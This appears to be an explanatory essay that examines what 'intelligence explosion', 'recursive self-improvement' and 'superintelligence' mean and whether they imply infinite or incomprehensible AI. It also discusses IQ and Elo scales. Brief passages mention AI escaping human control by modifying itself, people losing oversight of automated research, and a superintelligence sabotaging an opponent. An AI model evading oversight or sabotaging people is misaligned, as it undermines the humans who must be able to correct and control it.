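# Whether an intelligence explosion would make AI "infinitely" or "incomprehensibly" smart

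## The idea of an intelligence explosion and the two descriptions of it

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems take over the research that produces better AI systems, and years of progress happen in months or less. The idea dates from the 1960s. By 2026 the companies that build the most advanced systems were discussing it as something that might happen soon, and some of their leaders were asking for limits on it.

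People who write about an intelligence explosion tend to describe the resulting machine in one of two ways. Some say it would be infinitely smart, or godlike. Others say it would be incomprehensible, so far above people that they could no more follow its thinking than an ant could follow a person's. Writers often treat the two descriptions as the same, and neither comes from the original argument.

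### Good's argument

The classic statement is by Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Irving John Good was a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on codebreaking during the Second World War. The passage that made the idea famous is only a few lines long, and it goes like this:

1. Suppose there is an "ultraintelligent" machine, meaning one that far outdoes even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity.
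2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So the ultraintelligent machine could design machines better than itself.
4. Those machines could design better ones again, and so on.
5. So there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would be "left far behind".

Good left the fourth step unstated. The philosopher Toby Ord states it in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), where he describes one AI creating a second, which creates a third. The explosion depends on this step, but the premises don't fix how large each improvement is or how long it takes to make. If every machine were harder to improve than the one before, the series could slow down instead of exploding, so the premises don't justify Good's word "unquestionably".

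The conclusion compares machines with people. Someone with a finite top speed can leave a runner far behind, and the runner may still understand how the other one runs. Good's own hopes depended on some understanding. He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", which requires that people can follow what it tells them. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* quotes this condition, but some other versions omit it, including the one in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's introductory *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*.

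Two remarks in Good's abstract lean the other way. Of the machines that ultraintelligent machines would design, he asked "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" But this is modesty about forecasting, and a person who could never have guessed a design may still understand it once someone explains it. He also supposed that humanity would probably build "the deus ex machina in his own image", so the religious vocabulary was there from the start, if half as a joke. His forecasts had mixed results. He thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would exist before 2000, a prediction that the novelist Vernor Vinge repeats in *Technological Singularity*, but none did. He also expected the first one to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", and the leading AI companies now build artificial neural networks.

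### How developers build an AI model, and why it can help with the next one

A modern AI model is a very long list of numbers, together with a fixed procedure for combining those numbers with an input, such as a question, to produce an output. Developers start with random numbers and use a program to train the model. The program shows the model a stretch of text, has it predict the next word or piece of a word, compares the prediction with the actual next one, and adjusts all the numbers slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this over trillions of words. In a later stage, the model attempts tasks such as solving mathematics problems or writing computer programs, and the training software reinforces whatever led to a correct answer.

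The model that training produces depends on data, compute and algorithms. Compute is the computing power used to train or run the model. Algorithms here means the whole method for building it, including the network's layout, the rule for adjusting its numbers and the choice of practice tasks. Compute requires money, chips and electricity, while better algorithms get more out of the chips a company already has. *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) gives the example of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that competed with OpenAI's reasoning models of the time after a training run that reportedly cost less than $6 million.

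A researcher looking for better algorithms thinks of an idea, writes code to try it, runs the code on a small model, and uses the results to decide whether the idea deserves a larger test. Nearly all of this work is text and code, which current models handle best. Good's second premise has therefore become a practical observation that AI research is one of the jobs an AI model might do.

To some extent, people already use AI to build better AI. Doing this over and over is usually called "recursive self-improvement." Ord lists cases going back to 2016, when researchers used AI to find better methods for adjusting a network's numbers during training. In 2022 an AI system found a more efficient way to multiply matrices, the arithmetic that takes up most of a training run. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, says in Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026)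 that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next. According to the same article, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude was leading 26% of the company's model research and development. By "leading," the company meant that Claude could do most of a given task from a high-level instruction, with people supervising.

The other reason the idea is persuasive is that AI can be copied. Training a model takes 100 to 1,000 times more compute than running it, on Hastings-Woodhouse's figures, so a company that has just trained a good AI researcher already has the machines to run many copies of it day and night. In September 2026, a group that included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic published a white paper on the subject. *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) reports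 the group's estimate that once models reach expert level at AI research, one developer could run a workforce equal to millions of top human researchers.

Whether such a workforce would cause an explosion is a separate question. The computer scientist Narayanan responded to Anthropic's figures by arguing that handing tasks to AI is several steps short of automating the whole research process, which is itself several steps short of an explosion. He cited the precedent of software, where many companies now have AI write nearly all their code. They ship somewhat faster, but they still need their engineers, and it is unclear how much better their products are. He also noted that the top level on Anthropic's own scale of automation still stood at 0%.

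### Who uses the two descriptions

"Incomprehensible" and related words are the easiest of these to find. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against unsafe superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work), published the article by Hastings-Woodhouse in March 2025. She writes that scientists have predicted for decades that self-improving AI will give rise to "systems beyond human comprehension", which is more than Good predicted. In December 2026, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) described the singularity to Newsweek's readers as a point where AI "advances so rapidly that it transcends human control and comprehension".

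Sceptics use the same language for the outcome they doubt. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) argues that the evidence does not point to a sudden leap to "incomprehensible superintelligence" any time soon. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport (2026) mocks the AI companies for claiming that their models will program successors far beyond "anything us measly humans can conceive". Believers and sceptics seem to picture the same end state but disagree about whether AI development is leading there.

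Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, was more careful in the podcast interview that Sanders was reporting. Altman wants governments to limit how far AI may exceed human intelligence, so that people can understand what is happening and foresee what comes next. On this view, the danger of AI becoming incomprehensible grows with the gap between human and machine intelligence, and people could avoid it by keeping the gap small enough.

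"Godlike" is a looser term, and the economics writer Noah Smith often uses it in different senses. Introducing the essay by Naam in September 2026, Smith predicted that the AI of 2040 "is going to look godlike" whether or not there is an explosion first. Two months later, in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) used the word for the plots of Vinge's novels, where AI becomes "godlike nearly instantaneously" after crossing some threshold. He also used it for today's AI, which he described as having gone from useless to "godlike at math". There it means very good at mathematics, which an AI can be while running on a finite number of chips. In an earlier essay, *My thoughts on AI safety*, Smith (2025) used the word in a sense closer to "incomprehensibly" smart. He wrote that what a "superintelligent godlike AI" would do seemed at first sight "utterly unknowable",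 and compared the question to ants wondering five million years ago what humans would one day do to their anthills.

Much of the religious language comes from people watching the industry. In *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, the New York Times columnist Douthat (2025) asked a former OpenAI researcher whether humans were going to merge with "some kind of machine god". Newport accuses the companies of trying to summon "a digital God". In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) criticises technology "prophets" for presenting God-like AI as inevitable.

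Hardly anyone who works on the subject says that AI would become "infinitely smart". The idea appears most clearly in a critic's account of what other people think. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published in The Technium in 2017, the technology writer Kevin Kelly argued that the notion of a superhuman AI rests on a belief "that intelligence has an infinite scale", for which he could find no evidence. Ord studies equations in which the level of AI rises to infinity by a fixed date, but is not sure that anyone in the field believes this will happen. Modellers typically expect their equations to stop matching reality before then. The introductory site AISafety.info states that a superintelligence "wouldn't be infinitely intelligent, or capable of solving any problem".

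Company leaders, who may have a motive to exaggerate, give large numbers or decline to guess. In *The Gentle Singularity*, published in June 2025, Altman wrote, "We do not know how far beyond human-level intelligence we can go". *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned in November 2026 about superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". Masayoshi Son, the head of the investment company SoftBank, gives a figure of 10,000 times. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, grants that intelligence may be very powerful but adds that it "isn't magic fairy dust", as quoted in *Quote of the day by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026).

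The popular idea that AI would become infinitely smart may come partly from the word "singularity". In mathematics, it can mean a point at which a quantity goes to infinity. Futurists borrowed the word for a turning point in history, and Ord remarks that it often carries an almost mystical undertone.

### Speed, height and intelligibility

Smith's phrase "godlike nearly instantaneously" combines a claim about how capable AI becomes with a claim about how quickly it gets there. Newsweek's definition joins a claim about pace to a claim about understanding, as though the second followed from the first. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Williams (2026) similarly complains that each of the usual claims about superintelligence combines a view about the direction of AI with a view about its speed and scale, when a person can accept the direction and doubt the rest.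 When considering the two descriptions of the explosion, it helps to separate how fast AI improves, how capable it becomes and whether people can understand the result.

Researchers mostly talk about speed. In one scenario in the white paper that Olson describes, a year's worth of advances takes weeks. The group calls an explosion far from certain and lists shortages of compute, diminishing returns and the time that training runs take among the things that might prevent one. We can't infer from the speed of progress where it will stop. If AI research ran at ten times its present pace for six months and then stalled, the world would have made five years of progress in that time. That would shock everyone, but it would be far from infinite.

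AI could become vastly more intelligent than people without improving rapidly. Smith's godlike AI of 2040 could arrive through steady improvement. No one knows where the upper limit of intelligence is. Kelly asked in 2017 why it could not be at the human level or just above, while Ord allows that growth might level off only at many orders of magnitude above its starting point. People may also choose to stop somewhere. In November 2026 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, and that passing each threshold should require proof of adequate safeguards. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be.

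Whether people can understand an AI depends on the people as well as on the AI. Developers already have trouble working out what goes on inside their models, which AISafety.info mentions as an obstacle to AI editing itself, and those models are far from any endpoint of an intelligence explosion. So a system can be hard to understand without being very intelligent. A system might also be far better than people at some kind of work and still produce results that they can check and learn from. Altman does not think the limits OpenAI wants would have to last forever because, as he said in the interview that Sanders reports, "I think people will get smarter".

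## How intelligence explosion, recursive self-improvement and superintelligence are defined

Writers often use these terms for the same event. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) treat recursive self-improvement as the mechanism, an intelligence explosion as the process it drives, and the singularity as the supposed end state. Superintelligence is a level of ability, which a system might reach by any route. Each term has several definitions. A few include something infinite or incomprehensible, but most do not.

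### Intelligence explosion

Many definitions of an intelligence explosion are based on the pace of AI progress. For example, GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, the summary of a September 2026 white paper by Alan Chan (first author), Geoffrey Hinton and others, describes an explosion as "compressing years of AI progress into months or less". That is a finite amount of progress, however many years it covers. The group also warns that people may have little oversight of automated research and that "we might rapidly obtain superintelligent AI systems", but it presents these as possible results of an explosion, not as part of the definition.

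Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* gives no specific figure for how fast progress must be to count as an explosion, and a footnote calls the required speed "ultimately fairly arbitrary". The paper defines an explosion partly by its outcome, in which AI capabilities "rapidly increase to well past human performance". A burst of progress that ended at about human level would therefore count as an explosion under Chan's group's definition but not under Forethought's.

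The best-known survey question on the subject is also about pace, but the pace of technological progress as a whole. In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading machine learning venues, about 15% of those it managed to contact. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the question said some people argue that if AI does nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including further progress in AI. In less than five years, this loop could make technological progress "more than an order of magnitude faster", meaning more than ten times. Respondents were asked how likely this argument was to be "broadly correct". The bar is higher than Chan's in one respect, because AI could improve quickly while other technologies, such as drugs and batteries, were held back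 by their need for laboratories and factories as well as ideas.

AI Impacts put this question to a random part of the sample, and 299 people answered. The argument was "quite likely" correct (81–100% probability) according to 9%, "likely" (61–80%) according to 20%, and "about even" (41–60%) according to 24%. Another 24% chose "unlikely" and 23% "quite unlikely". Hastings-Woodhouse adds up the top three answers and reports that 53% of respondents thought an intelligence explosion at least 50% likely. This overstates the result a little, since "about even" includes probabilities below 50%. Only 29% clearly thought the argument more likely right than wrong, and 47% thought the opposite.

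*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that the median answer was "about even" in 2016, 2022 and 2023. These figures are dated, because the respondents were judging the argument before AI models did much AI research. The steadiness of the median over seven years suggests that most of them were reacting to the argument in the abstract.

More technical definitions are based on acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, defines a software intelligence explosion as "a self-sustaining acceleration in AI progress with fixed compute and human labor". With no added chips or researchers, any speedup has to come from better AI software. To rule out a temporary spurt, Tadepalli requires that each doubling of the level of AI eventually raise the growth rate by at least some fixed percentage. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did much to popularise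 the idea of self-improving AI, has a similar definition, in which thinking invested in better thinking brings accelerating returns.

Whether a change counts as an intelligence explosion can depend on whether the definition uses pace or acceleration. Suppose that AI research jumped to ten times its old speed and then stayed there. Chan's group would call that an explosion, since ten years of progress would fit into one, but it would fail Tadepalli's test because the growth rate stops rising after the jump. Now suppose that the level of AI starts out doubling once a year, and that each doubling raises the growth rate by just 1%. This passes Tadepalli's test, but progress would take about ninety years to reach ten times its starting pace, and people living through the first few decades probably wouldn't call it an explosion.

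Tadepalli also considers it reasonable to define the explosion as a technological singularity, where the level of AI "becomes infinite in finite time". In his model this definition always agrees with the one based on acceleration, though Ord shows that in other equations growth can accelerate forever without reaching infinity by any date. Both of Tadepalli's definitions are tests of a model. Even the acceleration test depends on what the equations do as the level of AI goes to infinity, which no real company could observe. Modellers expect their equations to fail before that point, so someone who predicts an explosion in this sense need not predict that the level of AI will actually become infinite.

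Writers also use the word "singularity" in different senses. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) note that people now commonly use it for the outcome of any rapid take-off in AI, even one without a mathematical singularity. Others use it for a limit on foresight. One researcher at a leading AI company defended the term in an interview, saying "I view it as an event horizon" and explaining that they could not see what building something that improved itself so quickly would look like. Like Good's question about future design principles, this is a point about forecasting.

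That interview comes from Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, which draws on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. The study defines an intelligence explosion in two ways. The main text describes AI building better AI, "faster and better than the last time", leading to "exponential growth in AI capabilities" that eventually needs no human help. The interview questions at the back describe explosive growth "beyond our comprehension". A researcher who expects AI to develop its own successors, but also to explain its designs to people, could easily accept an "intelligence explosion" under the first definition but would have to say no under the second. "Exponential" is also weaker than the rest of the main text's definition implies. Growth at a constant percentage rate is already exponential,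 and if each round is faster and better than the last, that rate rises too.

### Recursive self-improvement

Zhang and colleagues recount that Yudkowsky used the term "recursive self-improvement" narrowly, to mean self-improvement that expands a system's capacity to improve. DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo improved itself only in the everyday sense, becoming superhuman by playing against itself. Its designers had written the procedure that turned games into better play, and the program did not get any better at designing such procedures.

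The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, as summarised by Zhang and colleagues, distinguishes three levels at which a system can change itself. In self-modification, a program changes its own code without necessarily getting better, as some computer viruses do to avoid detection. Weak recursive self-improvement makes a system perform better within a fixed method, with diminishing returns. Strong recursive self-improvement improves the method of improvement itself. Zhang and colleagues judge that no system in use has convincingly reached the strong level.

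They describe strong self-improvement as starting a "potentially unbounded feedback loop". This is about as close as any definition of the term comes to infinity, but "unbounded" only means that the definition sets no stopping point, and something in the world may well stop the loop. If the first round made a machine 10% better, the next 5%, the next 2.5% and so on, the machine would keep improving forever but never become 22% better than it was at the start.

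*What Improves, Who Drives It*, a survey of the technical research by Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), also centres on the difference between better performance and a better ability to improve. They write improvement as a formula in which an "Improver" uses the current version of something and feedback on how well it did to produce the next version. The Improver is whatever proposes, tests, selects and implements changes, and it may be a person, a program or a mixture of the two.

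The formula's result depends on what the Improver is working on. In a method called Self-Refine, a model criticises and rewrites its own draft, which improves the draft but doesn't change the model. Further training on the model's own successful answers does change the model, so the benefit carries over to later tasks. Developers can also improve the "harness", meaning the memory, tools and instructions around the model, or the practice tasks it learns from. Liu and colleagues use the term recursive self-improvement only when the Improver itself also improves. A company could produce a better model every month without getting better at producing them. To check for recursion, it would have to measure the Improver separately, for example by giving the old and new Improvers the same starting model and comparing the models they produce.

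Their other question is who drives the improvement, meaning where the feedback comes from. People or another AI system may judge the results, or the feedback may come directly from the task, as when a computer program either runs or crashes. The system may also learn to revise the standards by which it judges. The source of feedback is separate from what is being improved, so an AI could be rewriting its own training code while people still decide which version is better.

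Ord uses "recursive self-improvement" very broadly. He includes cases where people still do almost all the work and cases where AI does all of it. The AI may edit its own files or build an entirely new system. Capabilities may explode, progress may only become a few times faster, or it may be that "the gains quickly fizzle out". By this definition, recursive self-improvement is already under way, but we can infer very little from that about how far it will go.

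The choice of definition now matters for legislation. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the American congressman Ro Khanna was planning a bill to ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist. Such a ban would stop things that every leading AI company does today if it used a definition like Ord's, but almost nothing for now if it used Yampolskiy's strong level.

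In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the critic Eryk Salvaggio (2026) objects to the word "self", arguing that what counts as the self depends on where people draw the boundary around the system. The system needs a signal to distinguish improvements from other changes. If a closed system supplies its own, he expects something like the howl of a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker. The many copies of a model that would do the research all come from the same training, so they may lack the variety of ideas that progress needs. As evidence he cites an experiment in which researchers gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference. The people who wrote those papers then graded the agents' research. The agents could do the engineering, but they tended to carry on with approaches that had obviously failed.

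One reply to the verbal part of this objection is that the loop does not need a single program that rewrites itself. Good's argument was about machines designing other machines, and Ord includes AI that builds a new system from scratch. A model could write the training code for its successor without changing any of its own weights, much as a toolmaker can use a lathe to make parts for a more accurate lathe. "Self" then refers to a line of AI systems, or to the company that builds them, and "AI-assisted AI development" would be a clearer name.

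Some theoretical designs do depend on a program literally modifying itself. The best known is computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a program that can rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the change is beneficial. Zhang and colleagues argue that a program can modify itself completely in this way only if it can obtain and use an adequate description of itself. This would be demanding for a model working alone, but much less so for a company, which keeps the code, the training records and the finished model in files that another program can read.

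Salvaggio's point about the signal is harder to answer, because renaming the loop does not explain how an AI would know that an unusual research idea was better than a conventional one. Zhang and colleagues observe that even the most sophisticated self-improving programs rely on tests that people designed. The experiment with the conference papers shows that the agents it tested had poor judgment about when to start again, but agents a few generations later might not have this weakness. A loop with people as judges is still recursive self-improvement in Ord's sense, though it cannot go much faster than they can judge.

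### Superintelligence

The standard definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defines it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He counts creative work in science, wisdom and skill in dealing with people among those fields. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a critical essay, quotes the definition in full. Bostrom leaves open whether the intellect is a computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue, and whether it is conscious. Like Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine, Bostrom's only compares the system with people, so it doesn't imply that a superintelligence would be infinitely or incomprehensibly smart.

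A comparison with people runs into trouble where people are already as good as anything can be. Yudkowsky, in *Superintelligent*, deals with this by grading performance on a scale for each kind of problem:

- Subhuman performance is worse than that of most people.
- Par-human performance is about as good as that of most people, better in some places and worse in others.
- Weakly superhuman performance beats all people most of the time and most people all of the time.
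- Strongly superhuman performance beats everyone by a significant margin.
- Optimal performance is impossible to improve on.

A superintelligence must be strongly superhuman or optimal at every kind of thinking. Tic-tac-toe shows why the definition needs "or optimal". A careful child can learn never to lose, so no machine can beat that child within the rules, and a superintelligence would only be as good as the child. Its moves would also be easy to understand. Yudkowsky adds that if it badly wanted to win a real game, it might sabotage its opponent, because the real world offers many more moves than the nine squares do.

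Yudkowsky writes that superintelligences are presumably "not infinitely smart, infinitely fast, all-knowing" or able to bring about every outcome they can describe. He warns against taking comfort from this, because a supernova is not infinitely hot either. He instead defines superintelligence by comparison with human judgment. A superintelligence may not know exactly how many hydrogen atoms are in the Sun, but a person should not be able to predict that its estimate will be 10% too low, since it would already have taken the person's reason into account. Similarly, if people can think of a plan that would serve a system's goals better than the one it has chosen, that is evidence that the system is not superintelligent. By this definition, people could not predictably out-think a superintelligence, but they might still be able to understand it.

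Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind set a higher bar for superintelligence than Bostrom does. They use "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) to mean a system about as capable as the median person at most intellectual tasks, and "ASI" (artificial superintelligence) to mean one that outperforms large groups of human experts at virtually everything people do. They imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. An ASI should reliably do better than this group, in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. This would be an extraordinary ability, but people can still describe it in headcounts and years. They add that an ASI would not be omnipotent, and might not be able to cure ageing or restore the climate.

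They place an ideal called Universal AI above ASI. It is the system with the highest possible score on a measure of intelligence from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two of the report's authors. The measure averages a system's performance over every task a computer could in principle set, with more weight on simpler tasks. Universal AI is "incomputable", meaning that no computer program can carry it out exactly, so real machines can only approach it. It is probably the closest serious concept to an "infinitely smart" machine, but a system can be superintelligent with a score far below the maximum.

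The essay that quotes Bostrom accuses many enthusiasts of imagining such an endpoint, a "next-to-infinitely-capable" being with the maximum of every kind of intelligence. It argues that such a system would need so much computing power and time that its solutions might come too late to help with problems like climate change. The criticism may be fair to some enthusiasts, but none of the definitions above requires the maximum of every kind of intelligence. Altman and Brockman have also proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, which would make no sense if the word meant a maximum.

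Campaigners and legislators use different thresholds for superintelligence. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing AI that could significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. Its description of superintelligence is close to Bostrom's definition. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced that September, sets a much lower threshold for ability. The bill covers AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains or tasks". Matching people at most tasks is roughly what Google DeepMind means by AGI.

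The senators also require that an AI be able to work autonomously for long periods towards broad goals, and that it have the potential to modify itself in ways that could plausibly get round human control. An AI must meet all the conditions in their definition or be easy to modify so that it does. A machine far cleverer than any person would therefore fall outside the definition if it could not change itself. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence in September 2026, according to ABC News's *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). A ban like this, like Khanna's proposal, would depend heavily on the definition chosen. Under Hawley and Blumenthal's wording it could apply to AI about as able as an ordinary person, but under Google DeepMind's it could apply only to AI that outperforms a whole profession.

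| Term and source | What counts | Anything infinite? | Anything incomprehensible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Intelligence explosion** | | | |
| GovAI | Years of AI progress in months or less | No | No |
| AI Impacts | All technology more than ten times faster within five years | No | No |
| Tadepalli | Self-sustaining acceleration with compute and staff fixed | Only as a limit in the model | No |
| Tadepalli's alternative | AI level infinite by a finite date | Yes, in the model | No |
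| Field and colleagues, interview questions | Self-sustaining, explosive growth | No | Yes |
| **Recursive self-improvement** | | | |
| Yudkowsky's narrow sense | The capacity to improve grows | No | No |
| Ord | AI helps to build better AI, even if gains fizzle out | No | No |
| **Superintelligence** | | | |
| Bostrom | Much smarter than the best people in practically every field | No | No |
| Yudkowsky | Strongly superhuman or optimal at every kind of thinking | No | No |
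| Genewein and colleagues | Better than large groups of experts at virtually everything | No | No |
| U.S. Senate bill | At least human level in most domains, autonomous, may escape control by changing itself | No | No |

### Having one without the other

Suppose a company has a model that is as good at AI research as its own staff but still poor at law, medicine and much else. The company sets thousands of copies to work on reducing the compute needed to run models. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that better algorithms usually bring about a threefold improvement a year. If the copies make three years' worth of progress in four months and then find no further improvements, the company can run 27 times as many copies on the same chips (3 × 3 × 3). Three years of progress in four months is an explosion by the standard of Chan's group. But the copies can do nothing that the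 original could not, and they are still poor at law and medicine, so they are not superintelligent by Bostrom's definition.

Ord calls this kind of event a "labour explosion", and says that a model of the feedback loop that tracks only the efficiency of AI describes this and not an explosion of intelligence. Definitions can blur the difference. A separate question in the AI Impacts survey was about machine intelligence "vastly better than humans at all professions", which was defined as vastly more capable or vastly cheaper. If the company's AI model had begun at human level in every profession, a large enough fall in its running costs would have met that definition without making it any smarter.

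Superintelligence could also arrive without an explosion. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which combines better chips, more chips and better algorithms, has been growing about tenfold a year. If that rate stayed constant, people kept directing the research, and AI's abilities rose steadily as a result, a system might eventually become much smarter than the best people in practically every field, without years of progress ever being compressed into months. Yudkowsky allows for this route when he says that people who talk about superintelligence have in mind either an explosion or "a limit state approached by a long period of progress". Only one of the four routes to superintelligence in the Google DeepMind report is recursive improvement. The others are larger versions of existing systems, new kinds of AI, and large groups of AI agents working together. According to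 the report, several of the four could happen at once.

In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked researchers to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI vastly better than humans at all professions would follow within two years of that point, and a 60% chance that it would follow within thirty. The researchers seem to have considered a slow arrival more likely than a fast one.

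## What it means to be so many times smarter

Masayoshi Son, the head of SoftBank, has been putting numbers on superintelligence since at least 2017, and the numbers keep changing. In *Realizing Artificial Super Intelligence (ASI) for the Evolution of Humanity*, Son (2024) told shareholders that it would be "ten thousand times more intelligent than humans" and would arrive in about ten years. To judge this claim, we need to know what will be 10,000 times larger and which humans it is being compared with.

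Son's other statements suggest several answers. Fortune (2017) reported that in February 2017 he forecast a computer brain with an IQ of 10,000 within thirty years, against 100 for the average person. In the same speech, according to Total Telecom's *MWC 2017 Masayoshi Son is smart but machines will soon be smarter* (2017), he compared the number of transistors in a processor with the number of neurons in the brain. Fortune's *Softbank’s CEO says you’ll end up like a mindless goldfish* (2023) reported that in October 2023 he said AI would be ten times as intelligent as all of humanity by 2030. If intelligence added up across eight billion people, AI would then be 80 billion times as intelligent as one person. That is eight million times the figure he forecast the following year for a later date.

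Son also changes whom he compares AI with. His letter compares it with "humans", while Daniel (2024), *SoftBank’s billionaire CEO says he was put on Earth*, reports a comparison with the most intelligent person on the planet. In December 2025, Son told South Korea's president that the human brain and a goldfish's differ by 10,000 times, and that people would be the goldfish next to super AI, according to AFP's *Softbank's Son says super AI could make humans like fish* (2025). His next annual letter, *Leading ASI's Four Key Areas to Become the No. 1 Platform Provider* (Son, 2026), gives no multiple. When a podcast host asked him about the 10,000 figure in October 2026, he answered that a thousand times was beyond doubt however one defined it, according to the interview carried by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, *软银CEO孙正义最新访谈*.

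The goldfish figure may refer to neuron counts. People have about 86 billion neurons, so a goldfish would need about 8.6 million for the figure to be right. A biologist could check that, but neuron count is a poor measure of intelligence. An African elephant, for example, has about three times as many neurons as a person.

Son wrote in a 2024 letter that superintelligence could cut traffic accidents to a ten-thousandth of today's level. A country with 300,000 accidents a year would then have 30. This forecast would be easy to test, because accidents can be counted and the count has a true zero, which gives "a ten-thousandth" a clear meaning. But better brakes or fewer cars could also reduce accidents, so the count would measure one hoped-for result of intelligence rather than intelligence itself.

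### Scales that rank and scales that multiply

The order in which runners finish a race shows who beat whom, but not by how much. Their finishing times also show how many times longer one runner took than another. Twenty minutes is twice as long as ten, because zero minutes means no time at all. Statisticians call the finishing order an ordinal scale and the finishing times a ratio scale.

Statisticians call a scale with equal steps but an arbitrary zero an interval scale. OnlineStatBook's *Levels of Measurement* uses Fahrenheit temperatures as its example. The ratio between two Fahrenheit temperatures depends on where zero is. Eighty is twice forty, but if Fahrenheit had put his zero at what is now 10 degrees, the same two temperatures would be 70 and 30. On the Kelvin scale, which starts at absolute zero, the warmer of the two is only about 8% higher.

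IQ is an interval scale at best, so dividing one score by another doesn't show how many times smarter someone is. Test-makers give the test to a large sample of people, set the average score to 100, and scale the rest so that 15 points equal one standard deviation, a measure of how much scores vary. A score therefore shows where someone stands among other people, and 130 is higher than about 98% of them. The 100 and the 15 are conventions. If test-makers had chosen 500 and 100 instead, a person who now scores 130 would score 700, and would seem 1.4 times as intelligent as average instead of 1.3 times. A research methods textbook from Open Textbooks for Hong Kong likewise notes that a person with an IQ of 140 is not twice as intelligent as a person with an IQ of 70.

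Son's figure, an IQ of 10,000, is also too high for any sample of people to give it a meaning. On the bell curve that test-makers use, the highest scorer among eight billion people would have an IQ of about 195. A score of 10,000 is 660 standard deviations above the average, and the curve predicts one such person in a population so large that its size would take more than 94,000 digits to write.

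The steps between IQ scores may not even be equal. In *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science*, Michell (2008) argues that psychologists assume mental abilities are quantities and have never tested whether they are merely ordinal. If they are ordinal, the step from 100 to 110 cannot be compared with the step from 130 to 140. Michell acknowledges that most specialists in mental testing believe they are measuring quantities. But even the ordinary textbook view rules out saying "times" about IQ. A ranking is still enough to say that a machine is smarter than every person, which is all that Good and Bostrom needed for their definitions.

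### The same progress on three scales

Chess does have a scale that supports multiplication. Players have Elo ratings, which go up when they win and down when they lose, and the difference between two players' ratings predicts how a game between them will go. Leaving draws aside, a 400-point lead means 10 to 1 odds of winning, and an 800-point lead means 100 to 1. In general, a lead of d points means odds of 10^(d/400) to 1.

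Ord explains that an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic quantity, the player's strength. The ratio between two players' strengths is the odds of one beating the other, so a player with ten times the strength wins ten games for every one lost. Under the Elo formula, a player rated 3,000 has odds of more than 5,000 to 1 of beating a player rated 1,500, even though the rating is only twice as high.

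Suppose that a chess program starts out level with a human champion, whose play stays the same, and that it gains 100 Elo points a year:

| Years | Elo lead | Odds of beating the champion | Share of games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |
| 8 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99.0% |
| 12 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |
| 16 | 1,600 | 10,000 to 1 | 99.99% |

On a graph, the program's Elo lead would be a straight line, its odds of winning would be an exponential curve, and its share of wins would flatten out almost immediately. Someone could use the first graph to argue that progress is steady, the second that it is explosive, and the third that it is nearly over, although all three describe the same games. Ord complains that papers contrast the "linear" progress of chess programs with faster progress elsewhere, when the difference may come from the choice of scale.

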